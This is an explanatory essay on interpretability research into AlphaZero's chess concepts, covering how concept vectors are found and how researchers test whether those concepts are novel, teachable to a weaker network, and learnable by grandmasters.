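# How to tell whether a machine's concept is new, teachable and learnable by people

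## What a machine concept is, and three questions to ask of one

A machine concept is a unit of knowledge in a trained computer system that helps the system solve a task and that another learner could acquire. Chess is a convenient place to look for machine concepts because programs have outplayed the best people since the late 1990s, players have recorded their games for centuries, and a rating system measures who is stronger. Much of the work has studied AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 and that reached superhuman strength without training on any human games.

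A chess position in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the puzzle. White is about to make the 37th move, with queen and rooks ready to attack on the kingside, the half of the board where Black's weakened king sits on f8. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, a rook capture on h5. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen to c1 as part of a plan to regroup the other pieces toward the far side of the board. This plan takes pressure off the Black king and needs many moves, which gives Black time to organize, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

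Schut and colleagues think a concept lies behind the move. They describe it, roughly, as piece maneuvers that span the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. A strong and surprising move is not enough to show that they are right, because AlphaZero may simply have looked further ahead than a person can, or the idea may be an old one that players forget to use in this sort of position. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how the program picks a move.

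### How AlphaZero picks a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the two parts of AlphaZero. One is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a position *s* and outputs a probability for every possible move (**p**) and an estimate of the result (*v*), where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. In symbols, (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*).

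The other part is tree search. Before each move, the program plays out many continuations from the current position, which branch like a tree. At each branch it favors moves that the network rates as probable, moves that have led to promising positions, and moves it has seldom tried. During training it ran 800 of these simulations per move. It then used the number of times it had tried each move to produce a new list of move probabilities, **π**, informed by this look-ahead.

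The network starts with random numbers, so its first games are nonsense. The program plays itself, notes the result *z* of each game, and adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the network misjudges the game's result. The middle term shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach the search's, and the last term keeps the adjustable numbers θ from growing too large. Training took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, a champion program that relied on hand-written chess knowledge, after about four hours.

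*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the fuller evaluation a year later, in which the program won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its edge over Stockfish did not come from searching more. More searching might still explain its edge over people, because by the same account AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of moves per decision and a human grandmaster considers hundreds.

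### Activations and directions

If AlphaZero holds a concept, we should look for it inside the network. A chess position enters the network as 7,616 numbers (119 grids the size of a chessboard). Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list and passes it to the next layer. These intermediate lists are the network's internal activations. In layer 19, near the end, the list has 16,384 numbers.

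Such a list works like a set of coordinates, so every chess position is a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses cats as an example. Different cats produce high values for features like furriness and pointy ears, so a network places them near one another, and a "cat" region forms.

A concept vector is a direction in this space, written as a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score that measures how strongly the concept is present. For example, if a layer has only three numbers and the concept vector is (1, 0, 2), a position with activations (3, 5, 1) scores 5, and a position with activations (0, 9, 1) scores 2. The middle activation doesn't affect the score because the middle entry of the concept vector is 0.

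A weighted sum can often capture even a rich chess idea. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A linear probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations, fitted to predict a known quantity, such as whether the player to move is in check. On positions not used to fit them, the probes did poorly when fitted to the raw input or an untrained network. For many concepts they improved sharply after about 32,000 steps of training. So AlphaZero contains many human chess ideas in a form that a weighted sum can detect, though nobody put them there. As McGrath and colleagues point out, the probes show only correlation, and a network may contain information that it doesn't use.

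Some causal evidence comes from language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known case, a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened it, the model wrote more about the bridge.

Schut and colleagues use the same geometry to look for directions that nobody has named. For a given position, AlphaZero's search yields the line of play it chose and others it rated lower. The researchers record the activations along both, **z**⁺ for the chosen line and **z**⁻ for a poorer one, and compute the vector **v** with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

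**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

The inequality means that some quantity stays higher along the chosen line than along the poorer one. A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequality as written, so a working version has to require some gap between the two sides. Keeping the sum small sets most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant ones. If the plan aims to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. A concept direction of this kind describes a sequence of positions, so it suits a slow plan like the one that starts with Qc1.

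Finding such a vector proves little by itself, because some vector of 16,384 numbers will nearly always satisfy a modest set of inequalities. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors stand for familiar ideas, or for something that applies to only one position, so they filter them.

### What a search for directions may miss

The linear assumption has a strong version, that networks store every feature as a direction, and a weak one, that they store some features that way. The strong version is false. Lee and colleagues collect the counterexamples: language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture, others that lay out numbers along a spiral when they add, and a recurrent network that uses nested shells to store an item's place in a sequence. The weak version is safe but hard to refute, so Lee and colleagues want anyone making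 a claim of this kind to name the model, layer, feature and dataset. Schut and colleagues call their own assumption strong and concede that they may miss concepts that are not stored as directions.

A probe can also miss a direction that exists if its categories don't match the model's. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a small model trained on move records of Othello, a board game with black and white stones. Probes for "black or white" were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%, because the model represented the stones relative to whose turn it was.

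Failing to find human concepts in a network does not by itself show that its ideas are foreign to us. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the factors they extracted from AlphaZero's later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network of grandmaster strength. They found that its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They call the deeper representations alien. That may be so, but in the Othello work, accuracy was about as low for black and white because the probes tested for the wrong concepts.

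### What counts as a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function, written by a person, that takes a position and returns a number. For example, it might return 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. This definition works for finding human ideas in a machine, but it cannot be used to find an idea that no person has had.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps to solve a task, and a unit because it is minimal, with everything irrelevant removed. In their example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can find the beaks on birds. To check that they have found a real concept, they test whether it can be passed to another agent and help that agent with a task.

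By this definition, Qc1 is not a concept, because it solves only one position. If there is a concept behind it, that concept must also help in positions the learner has not seen. The Qc1 position is then only a prototype, an example that shows the concept strongly.

Schut and colleagues draw two overlapping circles to show where such concepts might lie. *M* contains what machines represent and *H* what humans represent, along with the abilities that go with those representations. The overlap contains shared concepts such as the value of a queen in chess. *H* − *M* is what only humans have, and *M* − *H* is what only machines have. Their example of *M* − *H* is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

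The picture is helpful as long as readers remember that both circles can change. *H* could mean what one grandmaster can do, what all grandmasters together can do, or whatever is in a database of games. It also grows as people learn; Go players, for example, have studied move 37 ever since AlphaGo played it. *M* can differ between training runs of the same system. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs of AlphaZero on a standard opening where Black has two main replies that experts consider equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave nearly as much to the other reply. These are preferences rather than concepts, but they are a reason to avoid generalizing from one network to "the machine".

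In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose that people coin new words for the machine ones. Schut and colleagues instead use examples to convey chess concepts that have no names. We still need evidence to tell whether machines have any concepts that humans lack (*M* − *H*), and which ones.

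### Where the ability could come from

Schut and colleagues give three reasons a program could be better than every human: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge people already have, and knowledge people lack. They leave computing power aside and use the term "superhuman knowledge" to cover the other two.

Qc1 could be a case of any of them. Perhaps AlphaZero searched thousands of continuations and found that the attack after Rxh5 fails, and there is no more general explanation. Perhaps it applied an idea that every strong player knows, switching play from one wing to the other, in a position where people would attack out of habit. Or perhaps some feature of the position that no player has noticed indicates when the switch will work. Schut and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. They suggest that people have fixed beliefs about which ideas suit which positions,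 while AlphaZero moves more freely between the two sides of the board and puts less weight on material. If they are right, much of what they call "superhuman knowledge" is knowledge people already have, applied in positions where they wouldn't think to use it.

Computing power is hard to set aside. One could switch off the search and see how the network alone rates Qc1. A high rating would mean that the move did not depend on a search during the game. But over millions of games, training pulls the network's first guesses toward whatever the search found, so its quick judgment also comes from earlier calculation. The distinction between computing an answer and knowing it therefore depends partly on when the computing took place. McGrath and colleagues also find signs that the network looks ahead a little on its own, for instance by registering threats of checkmate on the next move.

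### Three questions with separate answers

Suppose some direction in the network does underlie Qc1. Is it new, meaning absent from a stated body of human data or knowledge? Is it teachable, a term used here only for networks, meaning that a weaker network does better on unseen cases after training on examples? Is it humanly learnable, meaning that people do better on unseen cases after instruction, within human limits of time and memory?

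Schut and colleagues have a measurement for each question. To test whether a concept was new, they computed a novelty score that compares the concept vector with activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker student network on prototypes. To test whether people could learn it, they had four grandmasters solve puzzles before and after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the others, as the invented cases below show.

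| Invented candidate | New? | Teachable to the chosen student network? | Humanly learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regrouping plan absent from all recorded games, which grandmasters can find in fresh positions after a few examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A 200-term formula for judging pawn structures that exists only inside one network | Yes | Yes | No: nobody can work it out at the board |
| The same formula, after a programmer publishes it | No | Yes | No |
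| A defense that works only when the fifty-move rule is about to end the game in a draw | Yes | No: this student's input leaves out the move counter | Yes |
| The advice to put a knight where no pawn can chase it away | No | Yes | Yes |
| A correction for an error peculiar to one network | Yes | No | No |

Publishing the pawn formula changes whether it is new, but not whether it is teachable or whether people can learn it. The correction in the last row helps only one network, so under the definition above it is not a concept, even if it is new. By contrast, this particular student can't learn the fifty-move defense, but a person can learn it from a one-sentence explanation, and so could a student with the right input.

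The order of testing matters too. Schut and colleagues apply the student-network and novelty filters first, and show grandmasters only the concepts that pass both. This saves the grandmasters time, and the researchers note that it is hard to predict which concepts people will manage to learn. But a concept like the fifty-move defense would fail the student-network test, so no grandmaster would get to try it.

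## The view that a concept is new if human games do not contain it

One website's public database holds more than 7.4 billion chess games, as Lin, Jin and colleagues note in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). With such a large record of human play, it is natural to define a new chess concept as one that human games do not contain. If people had a useful idea, they would presumably use it in their games.

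### The case for comparing with games

We can call something new only by comparing it with something else. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) draws on the philosopher Alan Musgrave's standard that a thing is new if the theories of its field do not already provide it. A collection of human games suits this comparison because researchers can name it, date it and search it again when someone disputes that a concept is new.

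Checking whether human games contain a concept avoids the argument about labels that arises when experts are given a description of it and asked whether they have seen it before. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because the words come from existing ideas. Someone who hears "piece maneuvers that span the whole board" can fairly reply that coaches have taught this for a century. Nearly every complex chess idea is also related to some general one, such as giving up material for activity, so experts could argue indefinitely about whether the complex idea is new.

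The comparison is also likely to find something new, because AlphaZero learned by playing itself and so nothing tied it to human habits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects anecdotes about game-playing programs and argues that training on reward lets them discover strategies with no human precedent. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) reports that AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing the program's move 37 at one in 10,000.

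A concept isn't new just because a machine learned it independently of people. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* suggests that what a model learns is more novel the more it comes from optimization on data and the less it comes from background knowledge. By that standard, AlphaZero's knowledge of a queen's value would be highly novel, even though every beginner has it. McGrath and colleagues found many human ideas like this in AlphaZero's network, so someone has to check whether a concept already appears in human play.

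### Finding candidate concepts

Schut and colleagues begin with AlphaZero's own games and two versions of the program that are 75 points apart on the Elo chess rating scale, which means the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. They keep the positions where the two versions prefer different moves. The stronger version has presumably learned something about these positions late in its training. Late learning suggests that a concept is complex, but the researchers say that it doesn't make the concept new to people.

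For each position they then look for the smallest concept vector **v** that scores AlphaZero's chosen line above poorer ones. The full version of the method uses poorer lines that branch off at several points, and solves this problem:

minimize ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *T̃*

Here ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of **v**, *t* counts the positions along a line of length *T*, and *j* is the point where a poorer line branches off. The last branching point *T̃* is *T* − 5, so that every poorer line still has some depth.

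The extra branches help because a single comparison can produce the wrong concept. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the chosen line must score at least 1 higher than any poorer line. The chosen line has activations (2, 1) and a poorer line has (1, 3). The smallest vector that separates them is (0, −0.5), which means "keep the second neuron low". Now add another poorer line with activations (1, 1). Its second neuron has the same activation as the chosen line's, so that vector can't separate the two. The smallest vector that handles both comparisons is (1, 0), which means "keep the first neuron high".

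The researchers hope that many comparisons will remove such accidents, along with vectors that mix several ideas. They also discard pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily. If an idea matters only to the player carrying out the plan, they apply the inequality at every second position.

The problem is convex, which means the average of any two allowed vectors is also allowed, and its sum is no larger than the average of their two sums. A computer can therefore find the smallest sum without getting stuck on a solution that is only better than its neighbors. Convexity guarantees a good answer to the mathematical problem, but it is not evidence of whether people know the idea.

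### Counting the directions in each set of games

To see where new concepts might be, Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmaster games. They fed both sets through AlphaZero's network and stacked the activations in a matrix for each layer, with one row per position and one column per neuron.

They then computed the rank of each matrix, which is the number of independent directions needed to build all its rows. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) has rank 2, because the third row is the sum of the first two.

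| Positions from | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Largest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games have 412 more directions than the human games, a gap of about 5%. In layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, the gap is 227 directions, or about 3.5%. In layer 20, both sets span all 64 dimensions, so no concept there could count as new by this measure. The researchers therefore searched layers 19 and 23.

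In layer 19, the AlphaZero sample must contain at least 412 independent directions that the human sample lacks. It is much less clear that these directions are concepts. Schut and colleagues offer rank only as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, and it is a rough proxy. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions for a single idea. The 412 directions could contain hundreds of ideas, a handful, or just traces of unusual positions.

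The researchers anticipate part of this objection. AlphaZero plays longer games than people do, so its positions may be more varied, which could raise the rank without any new concept. They argue that if this were the explanation, AlphaZero's games would also have the higher rank at the input, but their rank there is 728, compared with 730 for human games.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the network isn't linear. Suppose a network takes a number *x* and outputs the pair (*x*, *x*²). The inputs 1, 1, 1 and the inputs 1, 2, 3 both have rank 1. The outputs for 1, 1, 1 still have rank 1, but the outputs for 1, 2, 3 have rank 2. So variety that doesn't raise the rank of the inputs can still raise the rank deeper in the network.

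Sample size raises a similar problem. Schut and colleagues used more positions than there are neurons in any layer, so the number of positions doesn't cap the rank. But the rank could rise as they add positions, and at different rates for the two sets. A simple check would be to split the grandmaster games by decade or by player and compare the ranks. If two sets of human games also differ by 5%, the gap between people and AlphaZero is very weak evidence that AlphaZero's concepts are new.

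### Scoring a single concept

The ranks describe whole collections of games. To judge one concept, Schut and colleagues ask how well they can rebuild its vector from directions typical of human games, and how well from directions typical of AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

score(**v**) = min ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**h**ᵢ‖² − min ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**a**ᵢ‖²

The vectors **h**ᵢ come from human games and the vectors **a**ᵢ from AlphaZero's. Each sum uses the first *k* of them, with the weights βᵢ and γᵢ that bring the rebuilt vector closest to **v**. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries of the difference between **v** and the rebuilt vector. A positive score means that AlphaZero's vectors rebuild **v** more closely than the human ones do.

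Suppose a layer has three neurons, and these are the first two directions for each set of games:

- human games: **h**₁ = (1, 0, 0) and **h**₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- AlphaZero's games: **a**₁ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and **a**₂ = (1, 0, 0)

For the concept vector **v** = (1, 1, 2), the best reconstruction from both human directions is (1, 1, 0), with a leftover of (0, 0, 2) and an error of 4. With both AlphaZero directions, the best weights are 2.2 and 1, which give (1, 1.32, 1.76), with a leftover of (0, −0.32, 0.24) and an error of 0.16. The score is 4 − 0.16 = 3.84, so the concept looks new.

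A different vector, (2, 1, 0), lies entirely within the human directions. Its human error is 0 and its AlphaZero error is 0.64, so its score is −0.64 and the concept looks familiar.

Setting *k* to the full rank would favor AlphaZero's games, which have more directions, so Schut and colleagues try various values and accept a concept only if AlphaZero's error is smaller at every one. In the example, **v** also passes at *k* = 1, with an error of 5 for the human games and 1.16 for AlphaZero's. The filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the earlier test on a student network, and the rest counted as novel.

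The published formula appears to contain a slip. Singular value decomposition, the standard technique for finding such directions, splits a matrix **Z** into **U****Σ****V**ᵀ. The formula uses the columns of **U**. With one row per position, each of these columns has 17,184 entries, while a concept vector in layer 19 has 16,384, so no weighted sum of them can produce a concept vector. The columns of **V** have the right length. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, uses this notation, and the 2025 journal version keeps it.

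The researchers most likely stored positions as columns when they ran the calculation, in which case **U** is correct and the score works as they describe. Outsiders can't confirm this because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The general approach is easier to check on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the comparison of chosen and poorer lines to this program.

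### Can the score mistake an old idea for a new one?

A concept can look new even when human games contain it. One reason is that the score uses only the first *k* directions from singular value decomposition, which orders them by how much of the activations they account for. Suppose human games in the example also contain the direction (0, 0, 1), but so rarely that it comes third. With *k* = 2, the score for **v** is still 3.84, and the concept looks new although people have played it. At moderate values of *k*, the score therefore measures whether an idea is prominent in human games, not whether it is present at all.

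The test also favors the candidates, because Schut and colleagues derive the concept vectors from positions in AlphaZero's games. We should therefore expect directions from AlphaZero's games to rebuild them fairly well. It would help to compute the same score for vectors that represent well-known ideas, found in the same positions by the same method. If most of those pass too, a pass rate of 72.9% is unimpressive.

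AlphaZero's network also encodes both sets of games. It learned to draw distinctions that matter in the positions it reached while playing itself. It may encode two typical human positions almost identically because it seldom reached either, and human games would then seem to have fewer directions than they do.

One could repeat the comparison with a network trained on human games. *Playing Dumb* (2026) extracts thousands of features from one such network, Maia-2, and matches them against 93 labeled chess concepts, so tools for studying such a network exist. If human games had the higher rank inside Maia-2, the gap in layer 19 would be due more to the choice of network than to chess.

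The choice of positions matters even for familiar ideas. Lomasov and colleagues fitted concept vectors on ordinary chess positions and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Accuracy for knight outposts, squares where a knight sits safely in enemy territory, fell from 83.6% in ordinary chess to 72.4% in Chess960. They conclude that their network relies on memorized patterns. Whatever the cause, a direction that represents an old idea in one kind of position can represent it less well in another. AlphaZero steers games into positions that people seldom reach, so an old idea could be represented there by an unfamiliar direction.

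Schut and colleagues respond to the concern about linearity by saying that a purely linear search can still find useful concepts. This is a fair defense of the search, since a few real discoveries would be enough, but it doesn't justify the rank comparison, because a curved arrangement adds dimensions without adding ideas.

### What players know and don't play

Even a perfect comparison with games would leave out much of what people know. A grandmaster may think of a plan, see a flaw in it and play something else. Books and private analysis contain ideas that opponents have never allowed anyone to play. A database can also include moves with no concept behind them, since an amateur might play Qc1 by accident.

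Judging novelty by human games departs from Musgrave's standard, which is based on what the theories of a field provide. Games record what players did, which may differ from the theories in their heads and books. In chess the two will often match, because players have strong reasons to use whatever they know. They are most likely to differ on slow, risky plans, the kind Schut and colleagues are looking for, because a player can understand such a plan and still avoid it in a timed game.

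The date of the collection also matters. AlphaZero often pushes its rook's pawn to h6 to hem in the opposing king, and Press and Golubev note that chess masters drew attention to this tactic in a 2019 book. Players who read it could then use the idea. A database that runs to the present may therefore include games influenced by AlphaZero, so ideas that were new when the program found them would not look new.

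Experts can draw on books and analysis that games leave out, which is a reason to ask them whether a concept is new. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) presents an expert review of chess puzzles that an AI system composed to be novel and counterintuitive. Asking experts brings back the subjectivity that the novelty score was supposed to avoid. A sensible study would probably use both the score and expert review, and look most closely at the concepts where the two give different results.

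### New to whom, and in what way

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A child who works out alone how to force checkmate with a queen and king has an idea of the first kind, because chess players have long known the method.

Everything AlphaZero learned was new to it, and a plan could be new to one grandmaster but familiar to another. The novelty score is an attempt to measure what is new in the history of human chess, using a sample of games as a partial record of that history.

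Some researchers measure personal novelty. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) studies AI agents that work on machine learning tasks. A language model lists the concepts in each attempt, and a score measures how far each concept is from the nearest one in the agent's earlier attempts. According to the paper, such scores are highly sensitive to how the concepts are extracted. Chess researchers face the same difficulty, because an extraction method that blends two old ideas into one vector will make them look like one new idea.

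Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, has a stricter test. On her account a truly new concept is one that the learner can't express in the concepts they had before. A child who thinks that numbers are what you get by counting can't define one third in those terms, and has to rebuild the idea of number to make room for it. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone could learn such a concept.)

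Carey's test lets us distinguish three ways a chess concept might be new. It might be a new primitive, which cannot be described in existing chess terms. It might be a new combination, such as a known pawn sacrifice that works only together with a known regrouping of the pieces. Or it might be a known idea applied where people would not apply it, like the switch to the other side of the board in the Qc1 position.

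Primitives are probably rare in chess. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) argues that the existing vocabulary is roughly sufficient for any single chess position, but that a single mathematical problem can require a concept that doesn't exist yet. Its example is coloring, which is unavailable to someone who can talk only about where pieces are placed.

In a well-known puzzle, the task is to cover a chessboard with dominoes after two opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. Trying placements one by one could take a very long time, but the coloring of the board shows that the covering is impossible. Every domino covers one white and one black square, and the missing corners have the same color, so 32 squares of one color remain and 30 of the other.

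Even in this example, whether coloring is new depends on what counts as the old vocabulary. Someone who knows arithmetic can define a square's color by whether the sum of its row and column numbers is even. So by Carey's test, coloring is new relative to a vocabulary of placements but not relative to arithmetic.

The novelty score resembles Carey's test in that it measures whether human directions can express a concept. However, the directions **h**₁, **h**₂ and so on are patterns in AlphaZero's activations rather than human concepts, and most have no name.

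Suppose the network has a separate direction for positions that combine two familiar features, and human games almost never contain that combination. The direction would score as new, even though any player could describe it by naming both features. So a high score is compatible with all three senses.

### Which sense AlphaZero's concepts meet

Schut and colleagues' graphs are better evidence on this point. They connect AlphaZero's concepts to concepts that people have labeled, taken from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of expert-chosen positions sorted by theme, and from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. The weight of each connection depends on how strongly its two concepts are related and how often they occur together.

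The concept they discuss in most detail is linked to two familiar ideas, space and recapture. The link from the concept to space for White is positive, as we would expect if the plan gains territory. The link from space back to the concept is negative, and the researchers suggest that a player with little space finds it easier to gain some. The links with recapture are positive in both directions, perhaps because the plan wins back material later.

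These links make a new combination plausible, and the researchers describe the concept in much the same way. They say that its novelty lies in combining strategies known from other contexts and applying them in these positions, so their claim does not require a new primitive.

A Lichess blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, argues for an even more modest reading. In one of the study's positions, AlphaZero uses a bishop move to provoke a small pawn advance, which is an old trick. The advance matters because of a queen sacrifice several moves later, which is good for White if the pawn has moved and bad otherwise. The blogger thinks strong players often know and notice the idea but miss a critical move later in the line. If so, AlphaZero was using a concept people already had and calculating better than they did.

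The graphs can't settle this. They also can't rule out a primitive, because even a completely foreign idea that helps White would probably tend to go with more space. A more direct test would use only the human-labeled concepts to predict which unseen positions AlphaZero's concept applies to. If a short formula can do this, the concept is a combination of old ones. If not, the concept might be a primitive, or the list of labels might just be poor.

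Researchers often take their list of chess labels from Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Stockfish switched its main evaluation to a neural network in 2020 and removed the hand-written one entirely in 2023, so no newer version of the list exists. Ideas that players have named since 2016 are missing from it and could be mistaken for machine inventions.

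More recent work examines how much of an engine's play familiar terms can cover. Press and Golubev had eight language models write chess motifs as short programs that return true or false for a position. They kept a motif if its frequency was more than one percentage point higher in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, and if it didn't largely repeat a stronger motif.

The models produced 192 motifs. Of the 44 from GPT-5.5, 37 combine several chess ideas, as do 19 of the 20 from Fable 5. One of the odder motifs, from GLM-5.2, counts only the pieces in a block of central squares and requires a two-point lead there. A player may never have thought of this but would understand it at once. It shows that an idea can be unfamiliar and still consist entirely of old parts.

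The researchers tested how well the motifs explained Stockfish's preferences in positions the models had not seen. A motif had to hold in positions where the advantage survived, but not after a weaker first move or a later mistake. Its score was the lowest of its accuracies on these three kinds of position. Fable 5's motifs had the highest average score, 29.6%.

That leaves much unexplained, but it isn't evidence that 70% of the engine's chess is alien to people. When the researchers looked at the answers and picked the best motif for each position from all eight models, the average rose to 66%. Some of that rise is luck, since picking from up to 24 motifs after seeing the answers always raises the average. Still, familiar terms seem to cover much more than any single model expressed. The motifs describe positions, though, and may not match how the engine chooses its moves.

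Lin and colleagues extracted features from the network of Leela Chess Zero and wrote rules in ordinary chess terms for about 20 of them. One feature responds to pieces that a pawn can capture. When this feature is active, its rule holds 97% of the time, and the feature is active in about 87% of the cases that the rule describes. Another feature responds to squares where the opposing queen threatens checkmate. When it is active, its rule holds 67% of the time, but it is active in only 10% of the cases that the rule describes.

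Lin and colleagues attribute the low figure to the network splitting a human category into finer ones. That is plausible, and one of those finer categories could reflect an idea that people have not named, because something beyond the human rule must determine which tenth of the threats activates the feature. They chose features they could interpret and extracted them from positions in human games, so we can't infer from their results how much of the network lies outside chess vocabulary. Researchers looking for new primitives could start with these partial matches and check whether a longer rule in familiar terms accounts for the remaining cases.

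## The view that a concept is teachable if a weaker network can absorb it

A direction in AlphaZero's network can score as new and still be useless to anyone else. It may just happen to separate the chosen move from poorer ones in one position and have no bearing on others. To screen out such directions, Schut and colleagues train a weaker network on examples of the concept. They count the concept as teachable if the weaker network then chooses the same move as AlphaZero more often in positions it has not seen.

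Testing a concept on a weaker network takes much less human time than testing it on people. Schut and colleagues asked each grandmaster for five hours of work, which covered only three or four concepts, while a computer can work through a long list of candidates. Researchers can also repeat the test by restoring the student network to its earlier state and teaching it again with different examples, which they can't do with a grandmaster who has already seen the solution. And nobody has to put the concept into words, which avoids the arguments about labels that make novelty hard to judge.

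### How the test works

To find prototypes of a concept, the researchers sample 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games. For a static concept, which is visible in a single position (an advantage in space, for example), they score each position with the concept vector and keep the top 2.5%, or 750 positions.

The researchers are looking for new concepts that are dynamic, meaning they unfold over several moves. To find prototypes of these concepts, they run AlphaZero's tree search on each position and compare the line it chose with a poorer one. The position counts as a prototype if the chosen line scores at least as high as the poorer one on the concept vector at every step. The researchers used the same condition to find the vector.

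Even a meaningless vector would have prototypes by this rule. At each step it would favor the chosen line about half the time. Over five steps, if the steps were independent, it would pass in one position out of 32, or more than 900 of the 30,000. The true number would probably be higher, because consecutive positions resemble each other. So the existence of prototypes is weak evidence that a vector is meaningful, and the researchers have to check whether studying some of them helps with the rest.

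Next they choose a student. It has to understand chess, since nobody could teach a network the whole game from a few hundred positions, but it must not already have the concept. They use a checkpoint, a saved copy of AlphaZero's own network from earlier in its training. For each checkpoint they measure how often its favorite move is also the final network's favorite:

overlap = (number of prototypes where the top moves match) / (number of prototypes)

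The student is the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2. For example, if one checkpoint agrees with the teacher on 36 of 200 prototypes (18%) and every later one agrees on at least 50 (25%), the checkpoint with 18% overlap becomes the student.

The researchers then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. On the training set, they adjust the student so that its move probabilities approach the teacher's. The quantity they make small is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the training positions:

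KL(π_teacher, π_student) = Σ π_teacher(*a*) log [π_teacher(*a*) / π_student(*a*)]

The sum runs over the possible moves *a*. Suppose a position has three moves, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The divergence is about 1.03. If training brings the student to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence falls to about 0.02, and it reaches zero when the two agree exactly. To filter concepts, the researchers train each student for only five epochs (full passes through the training set), which they found was enough to indicate the result of longer training.

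Finally, the researchers measure the overlap again on the test prototypes, where memorizing the training positions can't help. Any teaching from a much stronger player might improve a weak network, so they also train a comparison student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with the same teacher supplying the move probabilities.

### How to read the results

The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 survived, and the novelty filter then reduced these to about 17.

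The 2.4% figure is the share of candidate vectors that passed the test, not the share of AlphaZero's concepts that are teachable. Many of the rejected vectors were probably never concepts, since Schut and colleagues expected some to fit only one position. Others may represent real concepts that take more than five epochs to learn. The researchers don't report how much a student had to improve to pass, so we can't tell how the figure would change with a more lenient standard.

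The surviving concepts transferred quickly. Students matched the teacher's moves about as often after 50 epochs on a small set of prototypes as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 100,000 epochs of self-play, according to the 2023 preprint, or 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations, according to the 2025 journal version. These counts aren't directly comparable with the students' 50 epochs, because an epoch on a few prototypes is much less work than one on a large dataset. The students also had a finished teacher to copy, while AlphaZero had to find the good moves and learn the rest of chess at the same time. So the comparison shows that learning from a teacher is much faster than discovery, which is also true of people.

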